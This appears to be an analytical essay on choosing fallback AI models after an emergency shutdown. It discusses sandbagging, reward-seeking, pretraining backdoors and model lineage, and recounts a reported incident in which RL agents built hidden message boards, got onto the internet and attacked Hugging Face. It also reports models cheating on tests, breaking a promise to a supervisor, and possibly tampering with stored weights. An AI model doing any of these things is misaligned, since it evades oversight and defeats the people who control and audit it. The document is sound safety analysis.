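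The moving baseline is a particular problem in an emergency, because a shutdown changes which models an attacker can use. Suppose five strong models can all do the same dangerous thing, and a government suspends four of them. Before the order, the fifth added little to the danger because an attacker could use any of the others, but afterwards it is the best tool an attacker can get. Assessors should therefore compare a fallback model with what will remain available after the shutdown, including open-weight models that nobody can withdraw.

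Greenberg Traurig warned that customers moving to Opus 4.8 might need to review their data handling, testing and promises to clients again. It also advised companies to check model aliases and routing rules, since a system might still point to the suspended models. The disruption continued after Fable 5 returned. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints from some users that the model now blocked basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks.

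### Models that hide what they can do

The inability argument also assumes that tests would reveal a dangerous ability. Sometimes tests miss one because the testers don't try hard enough to draw it out. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

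A harder problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied whether investigators could catch it. In the main game, a red team of three or four people prepared five models. It trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Supplying the password had to raise accuracy by at least ten percentage points, which confirmed that the model still had the ability. The other three models were not trained to sandbag, but the red team could give any model odd habits, such as piling up double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

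A blue team then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It caught one of the two sandbaggers but wrongly flagged all three benign models, so it classified one of the five models correctly, compared with an average of two or three for coin tosses.

The sandbagging models were harder to detect when the red team had trained them to imitate the outputs of a real, weaker model. This is a problem for choosing a fallback, because a model meets the capability criterion by looking like a weaker model.

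In the next phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training brought out hidden abilities much better. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But the same training sometimes improved benign models too, so the blue team struggled to tell hidden abilities from newly learned ones and classified only two of the five models correctly.

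An assessor choosing a fallback needs to know how much each model can do at most, and doesn't have to know whether it was sandbagging. The assessor can therefore train every candidate on a few correct answers and judge it by its score after training rather than before, which is close to what Clymer and colleagues ask for. OpenAI's framework similarly handles sandbagging by using a method that overcomes it or assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. Some benign models will look more dangerous than they are, but that is tolerable if enough other candidates remain.

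The method is limited because training on one kind of task did not bring out abilities that the model was hiding on another kind. Assessors therefore need correct demonstrations of each dangerous ability, and they will miss any ability they didn't think to demonstrate. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag to pursue their own goals. Both sandbagging models were built on Meta's Llama 3.3, and the tests had clear right answers, unlike much real work.

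Other features of the experiment made the blue team's job unusually hard. The red team set out to fool the investigators, whereas a model that learned to sandbag unintentionally during training might show signs of it in its written reasoning. The results apply most directly to cases where a developer or an intruder has trained a model to look weak.

Assessors can also use evidence that a model can't fake, such as its size and the amount of computing used to train it. A model can lower its test scores, so scores far below those of other models of similar size and age are a reason to investigate further. The investigation should happen before an emergency, because 160 person-hours of work would take a team of four a full working week.

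### Tools and many copies

A model that fails a test on its own may pass it with help. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking is partly about what a "tool-augmented model" can do. Google DeepMind tries to test its models with appropriate scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organises its work) and extra computing power when they run, to estimate what people will build with them. It also expects any acceleration of AI research to come more from systems of models built into workflows than from a single model.

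A fallback model takes over the suspect model's setting as well as its work. The customer's software may give it the same passwords and permission to run code. If its developer tested it two years earlier as a chat assistant, it can now do things the tests never covered, even though its weights haven't changed. Google DeepMind's main trigger for a fresh assessment is a new version of a model with material gains in ability, so an old model with better tools or more access might not prompt one.

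Running many copies helps too. If one attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will most likely fail every time in a test of ten, so it will look harmless. Over 300 attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 95 percent. This calculation overstates the danger if all the copies get stuck at the same point, as copies of one model may well do. It also assumes that someone can recognise a success, which is often easy in hacking because the exploit either works or it doesn't. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so tests of one copy at a time can miss the danger from many copies.

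The natural remedy is to approve a model only for the setting in which it was tested. An entry on the assessors' list would state the tools, permissions and number of simultaneous copies that the tests covered, and a customer who wanted more would need a new assessment. These limits are also useful because weaker models do not always behave better than stronger ones.

### How quickly "weaker" changes its meaning

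In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to release. That August, GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest in which players break into practice systems. In November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent, according to Axios. OpenAI treated neither model as High in hacking, so two models with very different abilities were both classed below that threshold.

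An OpenAI model soon reached the higher threshold, Critical, as well. Six months after OpenAI released its first model treated as High in hacking, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, was Critical. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached that level. In tests led by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

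The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some of the work, strengthened the safeguards and judged them sufficient for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, most of which dates to 2023.

METR has a measure that helps to show what rapid progress does to a fallback. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the best horizon doubles every four months. A leading model released m months before the newest one then has a horizon of

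2^(−m/4) × the newest model's horizon

A six-month-old model has about 35 percent of the newest model's time horizon, and a year-old model has an eighth. Time horizon does not measure danger, since some harmful tasks are short and many long ones are harmless.

Even so, the example shows what is wrong with a rule that sends customers to the previous generation, because the fallback's abilities grow as fast as the newest model's. If a generation lasts six months, the fallback's horizon is always about a third of the newest model's. If the best horizon starts at one hour, a year later the newest model reaches eight hours and the fallback 2.8, nearly three times the best model's horizon at the start.

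If OpenAI had to stop Astra because its hacking safeguards had failed, it could move customers to Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it assessed at High. Once Astra has a successor, the fallback will be Astra, which is at the Critical level.

The alternative is to name one model that passed the tests and keep it available for years. Its abilities stay roughly the same, apart from what new tools add, but it becomes a worse substitute as customers start relying on stronger models. A company that uses a model to sort incoming mail could probably manage with an old one for a long time, but a company whose agents work alone on day-long programming jobs could not.

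A developer may be unsure whether even a model already in service has crossed a danger threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but wrote that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic has since released at least four newer Opus models, so Opus 4.6 is now old enough to seem like a fallback for an emergency.

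## Training that came before the suspect run

The only specific fallback model the AI Kill Switch Act suggests is an earlier version of the system. Engineers likewise go back to the version that worked when an update to ordinary software causes trouble. If a model picked up its fault in a particular training run, a model whose training ended before that run should not have it.

The argument for the timing criterion has four premises:

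1. The fault entered the suspect model at a time that investigators can find.
2. Nothing from the suspect run reached the older model.
3. The older model's weights are intact, and the developer can still run them.
4. The older model did not acquire the same fault by another route.

If all four premises are true, the older model doesn't share the fault, though it may have other faults or weaker safeguards. But being fairly sure of each premise is not enough. If investigators give each one a probability of 0.9 and treat them as independent, the probability that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. They can then conclude only that the probability of a shared fault is at most 0.34. In the earlier invented case, the fallback was worth running only if that probability was below 0.175. To show that by this argument alone, investigators would need to be about 95 percent sure of every premise.

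### Finding when the fault entered

Engineers can look up the cause of some faults. Google analysed a small training run, separate from its products, to see what happens when training acts on the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The model engaged in reward hacking, earning high scores in ways the designers did not intend.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a series of short posts on LessWrong, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, hacking-related words became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from about 11.2 percent at the start to about 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the training process, the model's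 rate of mentioning hacks stayed about the same, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the increase in unmentioned hacks.

If Google had trained a product this way by mistake, engineers could have used the training records to find the step where the pressure began and gone back to the last checkpoint before it. That would have undone whatever the model learned from the pressure, but it would not have produced an honest model, since the model was already hacking at the start and hiding about one hack in nine. Engineers can therefore use the records to date a cause exactly and still not know how much of the fault was there before it.

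When the records don't show the cause, investigators can search the checkpoints the way programmers search for the change that broke a program. They test a checkpoint from the middle of the run, discard the half that can't contain the first bad one, and repeat. This takes about log₂ N tests for N checkpoints, or about six for 64. The method works if every checkpoint before a certain point is clean and every later one is faulty, as might happen when someone adds a block of poisoned data halfway through a run.

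Many faults probably don't have such a clear starting point. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, followed one such fault, reward-seeking, through a real training run of OpenAI's model o3. Reward-seeking is the tendency of a model to do what it believes its grader rewards, even when its users or developer want something else.

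Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore had to set the two against each other. They could have described the conflict in the prompt, but a capable model might disbelieve the description or recognise a test. They instead trained copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned from them that the grader prefers one way of writing code and the developer another. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference in behaviour:

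gap = R(grader wants f, developer wants the opposite) − R(developer wants f, grader wants the opposite)

Here f is a feature of the model's work, such as single rather than double quotation marks in code, and R is how often the work has that feature. A positive gap means the model favours the grader. Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please a known party, and it mostly identified the right party. It worked less well on the model trained to please users, which still favoured the grader on three of the four tests.

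The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, from early to late in a run that trained for ability and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering different features and pairs of parties, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether its rival was the developer, the users or (as a control) European law. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the gaps changed little. The shift toward the grader was steep on short programming problems but weak or uncertain on some longer ones, and the researchers don't know why.

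They also tested the earliest and latest checkpoints for honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when it believed the grader wanted honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
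| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Højmark and colleagues prefer this scale for their coding tests because a percentage already close to 0 or 100 has little room to move. On either scale, the late checkpoint is much more sensitive to the grader than the early one, but the early one shows some sensitivity too.

A developer that wanted to go back to a time before the fault would have to decide how much of the fault to accept. Suppose the gap had risen in a straight line from 16 to 78 points over ten weeks. If the developer tolerated a gap of 20 points, it could use checkpoints from only the first five days or so. If it tolerated 40 points, it could use checkpoints from nearly the first four weeks and keep much more of what the model had learned. With about 300 attempts in each condition, as in this experiment, sampling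 error alone could also shift the measured gap by about seven points either way, equivalent to about eight days of the imaginary run.

The choice of test matters even more. On another set of tests, the early and late checkpoints reasoned openly about their graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. An investigator with only those figures would conclude that the fault was already present at the early checkpoint and had barely grown since. The early checkpoint was also not especially honest, breaking its promise well over 40 percent of the time before its training on the invented documents.

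For a fault like this one, the cut-off date for "before the suspect run" depends on the test and on how much misbehaviour the developer will accept, so the phrase can't mean "before the fault". The date should also depend on how much harm the outage would do. A hospital system with no other backup might justify a later checkpoint than a shopping assistant would.

### How far back to go

Software engineers faced a similar choice in 2024 over XZ Utils, a set of free data-compression programs found on most Linux systems. That March, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, investigated why remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He found a backdoor, hidden code that would let its maker take control of affected computers. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had added it after doing useful work on the project for more than two years and becoming one of its maintainers.

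Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had to decide which older release of XZ to return to. According to its security notice *DSA-5649-1*, the compromised packages ranged from one uploaded on February 1, 2024, to version 5.6.1. Debian went back to the code of version 5.4.5, the last release it had used before those packages.

In a bug report, the programmer Joey Hess asked Debian to go back further, to a version of XZ from before Jia Tan's involvement, because someone who had hidden one backdoor might have hidden others. He counted at least 750 contributions by Jia Tan and pointed out that version 5.4.5 still contained most of them. Another developer replied that going back so far would break programs that relied on newer features of XZ, including dpkg, which installs Debian's software.

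The later cut-off had a decent technical basis. Launchpad's *Publishing details*, the changelog of a package built for an old version of Ubuntu, explains why its packager stayed on version 5.4.6. The known backdoor relied on ifunc, a feature that lets a program choose between versions of a function as it starts, and XZ did not support ifunc before version 5.5.1alpha. The packager therefore judged that 5.4.6 should not be vulnerable, but still planned to move to a release with all of Jia Tan's changes removed as soon as one came out.

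That reasoning rules out only the backdoor people had found, not any other they might have missed. Hess's cut-off would have dealt with both, but it would have broken things that people needed. Debian chose the version that worked, and I think most operators of a critical service would do the same.

For an AI model, the suspect source might be a company that supplied training data, an employee, or another model that wrote practice problems. Investigators could go back to the last checkpoint that passes a test for the known fault, or to the last one saved before the suspect source contributed anything. The second option is safer but gives up more capability, as it did with XZ.

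Programmers can read a contributor's changes to software line by line and remove the bad ones, as XZ's original maintainer did over the next two months. Debian then returned to newer versions, and its *xz-utils* page now lists some from the 5.8 series. Nobody can reliably remove the influence of one supplier's data from a model, because all the training examples adjust the same weights. The dependable remedy is to return to a checkpoint from before the model trained on that data and train again without it, which could take months.

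### Ways round the date

A model's release date doesn't reliably show when its training ended, because developers often keep training a model after release and may keep the same product name. In the invented family introduced earlier, Model 1.5 came out before Model 2, the suspect model. If the developer later trained Model 1.5 further on practice problems written by Model 2, the updated version would be a derivative of Model 2 despite its lower version number.

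*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast of how AI might develop, describes an extreme case, a model called Agent-2 that never finishes training. Its developer updates the weights every day, using data that the previous day's version generated. "Older version" is then ambiguous unless someone specifies the day, and a fault that appears on one day can pass into the next day's data.

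Investigators therefore need to find out when the older fallback model's weights were last changed. They also need to check the rest of its setup. If the suspect model wrote the fallback's standing instructions, or left notes in a memory that both models read, it can influence the fallback even if those weights have not changed in years. A developer can deal with this by restoring the instructions and memory to the same date as the weights.

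An older model that received nothing from the suspect run can still have the same fault if both models learned from the same poisoned data. Pretraining data comes largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many planted documents it takes to give a model a backdoor. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on data that included documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, but 100 documents did not work reliably.

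Surprisingly, the number of planted documents needed hardly depended on the size of the model. The largest model trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest, so the planted documents made up a much smaller share of its data, about 0.00016 percent, but they still worked. An attacker therefore doesn't need to control a fixed fraction of the web, and could plausibly plant enough pages to affect even a large model.

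If someone had planted such pages in 2023, every base model the developer pretrained afterwards could have been trained on them. If users first noticed the backdoor in a 2026 model, investigators might blame its latest training run, go back two models and find the same backdoor there. Investigators who know the trigger can check the older model for the backdoor in minutes. Otherwise, they have to search the pretraining data or choose a model from before the pages went up. The experiment leaves some doubt about how serious this danger is, because its backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is a simple and harmless behaviour. The result may not hold for much larger models or for backdoors that cause more complicated behaviour.

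Two models can also learn the same bad habit separately because their developer trained them in the same way. Højmark and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning encourages reward-seeking in general, since working out what the grader wants is a good strategy in almost any training environment. They collect signs of reward-seeking in several models, including two that have served, or could serve, as fallbacks.

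Anthropic left Opus 4.8 running in June when it suspended Fable 5. Early in its training, Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and shaped its answers accordingly. When Anthropic monitored the model's internal activity, it also found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Anthropic found related signs in Fable 5, and they grew as training went on. This didn't make Opus 4.8 a bad choice in June, because the problem then was with safeguards. If the problem had been reward-seeking, Opus 4.8's earlier date would have given little assurance that it was safe.

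The other is GPT-5.6 Sol, the natural model for OpenAI to go back to if it had to stop Astra. In pre-release tests, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Some of the model's submissions contained code designed to reveal a task's hidden tests.

An older model may also have a fault that nobody looked for at the time. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which matters because people monitor models partly by reading their reasoning. Nobody knew about this ability when Google released the model, because the test that measures it did not yet exist. A model can go years without a recorded fault because the right test came late, so assessors should run the newest tests on old models before listing them as fallbacks.

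### Whether the old weights are intact

A fallback also has to exist, and developers retire old models because keeping each one in service takes up chips and staff time. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That protects the weights from deletion but doesn't oblige Anthropic to keep an old model ready to run.

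A model is easy to bring back if it is still running somewhere. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after many of them complained. GPT-4o was still running for businesses that used it through OpenAI's API. Restoring a model that has been in storage for two years can be harder. Stopping the suspect model frees its chips, but the software that runs models may have changed so much that it no longer works with the old weights. Developers can test for this by occasionally restoring an old model and giving it real work.

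They also need to know that the stored copy is still the model they saved. The usual check is a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. If even one weight changes, the program will produce a completely different hash. Launchpad's *xz-utils 5.2.4-1+deb10u1 source package in Debian* lists a hash beside each file of an old XZ release, so anyone can check a download against it. A developer could record a hash for every checkpoint it might want to return to.

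A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed since someone recorded the hash, so the model may already have been unsound by then. A match is also meaningless if an intruder could have replaced both the file and the recorded hash, so the hash belongs somewhere the intruder can't write to, ideally alongside an offline copy of the weights.

The intruder might be the suspect model. Developers let their models write code and run experiments, and an agent with permission to write to the company's storage could alter an older model's weights, the recorded hashes or the training data. It could also leave the weights alone and change the software that runs them. The important date is then the day the suspect model first had write access, which may be months before anyone noticed a problem. Any copy it could have reached after that day needs checking against a record it could not have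 reached.

Even a careful check has to take something on trust. Optimized by Otto's *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected with better Git and Debian packaging practices?* works back through the archived source code of XZ, but assumes that the machines Debian uses to turn source code into working programs are trustworthy, because auditing the finished programs would be extremely complicated. That assumption was reasonable for Debian. A developer whose suspect model had helped maintain the equivalent machines would have less reason to make it, and would do better to run the old weights on separate hardware with software from before the model had access.

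### The return to older models in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario describes in detail how a developer goes back to an older model. A fictional company, OpenBrain, comes to suspect that its best model, Agent-4, is working against it. In the scenario's "slowdown" ending, researchers take frozen copies of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolate them, and ask each the same questions about its earlier research. The copies can't coordinate their answers, and they contradict one another. OpenBrain then has enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down, and it restarts older models such as Agent-3 to carry on the work.

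The frozen copies are useful as evidence, but nobody in the story proposes running last week's Agent-4 as a fallback, since it lies too. OpenBrain instead goes back to the previous model, Agent-3, which is also flawed. *AI 2027* describes it as "misaligned but not adversarially so", meaning that it hasn't taken on the goals its developer intended but isn't plotting against the company. Agent-4 began as a copy of Agent-3, and further training made an existing fault much worse. As with o3, the company is choosing how much of the fault to accept.

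The story also goes straight from the shutdown to the restart, with no mention of whether the old weights were intact. Before the shutdown, Agent-4 handled OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it was well placed to tamper with stored models or with the records that would reveal the tampering. Copies of Agent-3 were checking Agent-4's code, but Agent-4 was much smarter. Before restarting Agent-3, a real company would have to verify that the weights were the ones it had stored.

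OpenBrain does not rely on Agent-3 for long. It trains a new model, Safer-1, which is still misaligned because its training environment is largely the same. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, a post on LessWrong, explains that the company uses Safer-1 anyway because it reasons in English, so people can read its thoughts and catch it if it plots. Safer-1 is less capable than Agent-4, however, and speeds up AI research twentyfold instead of seventyfold.

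AI 2027 says that its slowdown ending is not a recommendation. A story can't show that going back to an older model would work, but this one does show how much that may depend on things other than the model's date. Until Safer-1 is ready, OpenBrain relies on Agent-3 being less capable and less hostile than Agent-4, and Agent-3 thinks in an internal code that people can't read.

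## Which models count as relatives of the suspect model

A developer that stops a suspect model has to decide which of its other models to stop as well. If it stops too few, another model with the same fault may keep running. But nearly all of one developer's models are connected somehow, so stopping every model connected to the suspect one may leave it with no fallback.

### Degrees of relation

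Suppose that Model 2, from the invented family introduced earlier, is the suspect model, and that its developer has made a few more models. The family now looks like this:

```
Base model A
├── Post-training run 1
│   └── Week-6 checkpoint
│       └── Week-8 checkpoint, sold as Model 2 (the suspect model)
│           ├── Model 2 Legal (Model 2 with extra training on contracts)
│           └── Model 2 Mini (new weights, trained on Model 2's answers)
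└── Post-training run 2
    └── Model 2 Code

Base model B
└── Model 3 (same graders and practice tasks as Model 2)
```

Model 2 Legal is a fine-tuned copy of Model 2. Model 2 Code is a sibling, made from the same base model with separate post-training. Model 2 Mini was distilled from Model 2. Model 3 has its own base model and is linked to Model 2 only because the developer trained both with the same graders and tasks.

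The table lists these relatives from closest to most distant. It also shows which would have the fault if it entered during pretraining, and which would if it entered in the seventh week of Model 2's post-training.

| Relative of Model 2 | Fault entered in pretraining | Fault entered in week 7 of post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Week-6 checkpoint | Yes | No |
| Model 2 Legal (fine-tuned copy) | Yes, unless the extra training removed it | Yes, unless the extra training removed it |
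| Model 2 Code (sibling) | Yes, unless its own post-training removed it | Only if its run had the same cause |
| Model 2 Mini (student) | Possibly, through Model 2's answers | Possibly, through Model 2's answers |
| Model 3 (shared graders and tasks) | Only if its base model learned from the same bad data | Possibly, if the graders or tasks were the cause |

Closeness to the suspect model is a poor guide to risk until investigators know roughly where the fault came from. The week-6 checkpoint is almost the same as Model 2, but it does not have the fault if the fault began in week 7. Model 3 shares no weights with Model 2, but it could have learned the same bad behavior from the same badly designed task.

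The wording of a shutdown order also affects which relatives it covers. An order to stop Model 2 and its derivatives would cover Model 2 Legal and Model 2 Mini. It would not cover Model 2 Code, which descends from the same base model but not from Model 2, or the week-6 checkpoint, which is an ancestor of Model 2. An order that names only a product can fail to cover another product that runs on the same weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were two products with one underlying model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra.

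A fault has already spread to several models through a shared training setup. *AI News*, a post on the community site Skool, summarises a disclosure that OpenAI made on May 7, 2026. In some reinforcement learning runs, the company had accidentally let the reward depend on the model's written reasoning, which its own policy forbids. The mistake affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear sign that it had made the models harder to monitor, so it seems to have done little harm. But if it had caused an emergency in GPT-5.4 Thinking, a customer who switched to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini or the older GPT-5.1 Instant would have moved to another affected model.

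### The incident of July 2026

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had to decide which related models to stop. The trouble had started in training two months earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in May and June the company began reinforcement learning runs for several research models it did not plan to release. In most of these runs, the agents (copies of a model that use software tools to do tasks) were supposed to work alone, and many had no internet access.

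On May 12, an agent that was missing a file left a note asking for it on an internal software service that all the agents could reach. Other agents found the notes and started leaving their own, and by May 26 some agents had used the service to get onto the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that an internal team observed both behaviours around that time. The managers who handled the later security alerts did not understand what the messages meant.

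OpenAI missed another chance on June 27, when a security tool raised an alarm and staff traced the activity to a test of hacking ability. They decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 4 the agents' traffic took the service down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and resumed the tests on July 7. The agents had a new message board running the next day, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face.

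OpenAI did not notice the agents' activity until July 19, when another alert led its staff to them. On July 20, the staff connected the activity to the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) counts the week's delay among the report's main revelations, since a similar attack on a bank or a hospital could have done much more harm in that time.

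Most of the attacking agents ran on one of the research models. To find out where its behaviour came from, OpenAI used AI monitors to review the reasoning and actions recorded during a training run that had contributed to the model. As the run went on, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, especially when their intended tools were missing or broken. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Training sometimes rewarded this conduct because agents still received credit for answers they got by forbidden routes.

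These findings make post-training the most likely source of at least much of the fault. They also make it hard to tell how far the fault spread. OpenAI refers to "a" run that "contributed to" the model, so there was probably more than one, and the company has not said whether any of them contributed to other models. It did find that agents had occasionally improvised ways to communicate during the training of "some OpenAI models", not just the main attacker.

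### What OpenAI stopped, and when

The shutdown took ten days from the alert. According to OpenAI, its staff reported by July 23 that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models, and the company locked down the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and inference related to the main research model and "derivative models". On July 29 it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which it had only just identified.

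OpenAI does not define "family" or "derivative" or list the models it stopped. It also does not explain what was left to stop on July 25 if all the family's work had ended by July 23. The second order may have covered models outside the family, such as student models trained on the research model's outputs, or the first report may have been wrong.

The checkpoint found on July 29 is the most useful detail for anyone planning a shutdown. OpenAI calls it "low-traffic", which suggests that people or programs were still sending it requests. Another checkpoint is about as close as a relative can be, so it clearly belonged on the list. The company didn't know about it, or had lost track of it, while its staff were working full-time on the incident. A developer in that position could not have promised a regulator on July 25 that the suspect model and all its relatives were off.

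The response also affected models that were not under suspicion. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI confirms that the pause covered some of Astra's training. The company paused mainly because it wanted to secure the shared infrastructure before training any model on it again. No customers lost access because of the pause or the loss of the research model, which only a few OpenAI staff used.

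### GPT-5.6 Sol

The hardest case was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack and was also a commercial product. Sol agents ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data into a public dataset. OpenAI kept the production version in service throughout.

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the two models' parts in the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on the research model and about 5 percent on Sol. It would be easy to conclude that Sol was much better behaved, but the split also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched:

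(research model's rate of attacking) ÷ (Sol's rate) = (95 ÷ 5) × (Sol agents launched ÷ research-model agents launched)

The published reports don't give the number of agents OpenAI launched on each model. If the numbers were equal, an agent running on the research model was 19 times as likely to join the attack as one running on Sol. If OpenAI launched 19 research-model agents for every Sol agent, the two were equally likely to join.

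The two models can also be compared, more roughly, by how many of the agents that found the message board joined the attack. OpenAI's search found 1,074 transcripts of such agents from the research model and 122 from Sol. About 700 agents joined the attack, so the 95 to 5 split implies about 665 research-model agents and 35 Sol agents. That is roughly 62 percent of the research model's agents on the board and 29 percent of Sol's. These figures are approximate, and the agents differed in how long they were allowed to run, but the gap suggests that Sol's agents were less likely to join, though they still did so fairly often.

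OpenAI has said that the two models are comparable in scale, but not whether they share a base model. They could share one, or they could be related only through graders and training tasks. OpenAI's case for keeping Sol in service is the same either way. It says that the agents in the test ran without the production version's safeguards, and that those safeguards make such behaviour much rarer.

This kind of argument is reasonable for a product with many customers, because stopping Sol would have caused an outage and stopping the research model did not. But OpenAI kept a participant in the attack running, relying on its safeguards, while it stopped derivatives of the research model that may have done nothing wrong. Both decisions can be right if the outage would have done enough harm. OpenAI has not published an estimate of that harm or of the risk it accepted. Wijk and colleagues had to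 accept some of the same risk, because they used Sol to analyse most of the evidence, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

OpenAI's new monitoring rules are based on a model's ability, not its ancestry. Monitors must read the reasoning of models at least as capable as Sol whenever those models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra-class models, the requirement covers all tool use. Staff can apply these rules without knowing a model's family history, but a small student of the research model could fall below the capability threshold and escape the requirement, even if it had picked up the research model's habits. A developer could close this gap by also applying the rules to every known relative of a suspect model, however weak.

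### The model from Astra's family

On July 19, the day of the alert, agents running on another unreleased model regained administrator access to OpenAI's internal software service during a separate test, using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI says this model came from the same family as Astra, then its next planned release, but was distinct because it had different post-training, "where much of a model's behavior is shaped".

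The company had already told reporters on August 18 that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The two statements are consistent, since the July 19 activity played no part in that attack and the model was not Astra itself. But readers of the August 18 statement could not have known from it that a relative of Astra had broken into OpenAI's own systems a month earlier. Whether "Astra" was involved in that break-in depends on whether the name refers to one model or a family.

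OpenAI makes the argument from post-training in a single sentence, so some of its premises have to be filled in. It seems to run as follows:

1. The misbehaviour came from post-training and not from the base model.
2. Astra's post-training did not include whatever caused the misbehaviour.
3. So the other model's conduct is little reason to suspect Astra.

The evidence for the first premise is fairly good. OpenAI's monitors found similar misbehaviour growing over a reinforcement learning run, as one would expect if post-training caused it. Turning a base model into an agent that works for days on a hacking problem also takes a lot of post-training. If a fault enters that late, one model can easily have it while another built on the same base model does not.

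The second premise is the weak one, because two post-training runs count as "different" whether they use different tasks, graders and rewards or are identical except for the last week. OpenAI does not say what differed. It believes that the unauthorised communication began when models generalised from training in teamwork, in which agents share their work through an approved tool. OpenAI trains its frontier models in general to share work this way, so Astra may well have had similar training.

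The events of July also count against relying on this premise. Three models broke out of bounds within two weeks: the main research model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model from Astra's family. If their post-training differed, the differences were not enough to prevent this.

Another explanation for that pattern is that the models were all reacting to the same conditions. OpenAI tested them on 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and gave some agents far more time to reason than customers can buy. The unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of those discussed on the message board. The agents also read one another's messages and used one another's discoveries. Such a test might bring out bad conduct even in models with little common ancestry. OpenAI could learn more by giving each model the same tasks, with no messages from other agents, and comparing how often each one broke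 the rules.

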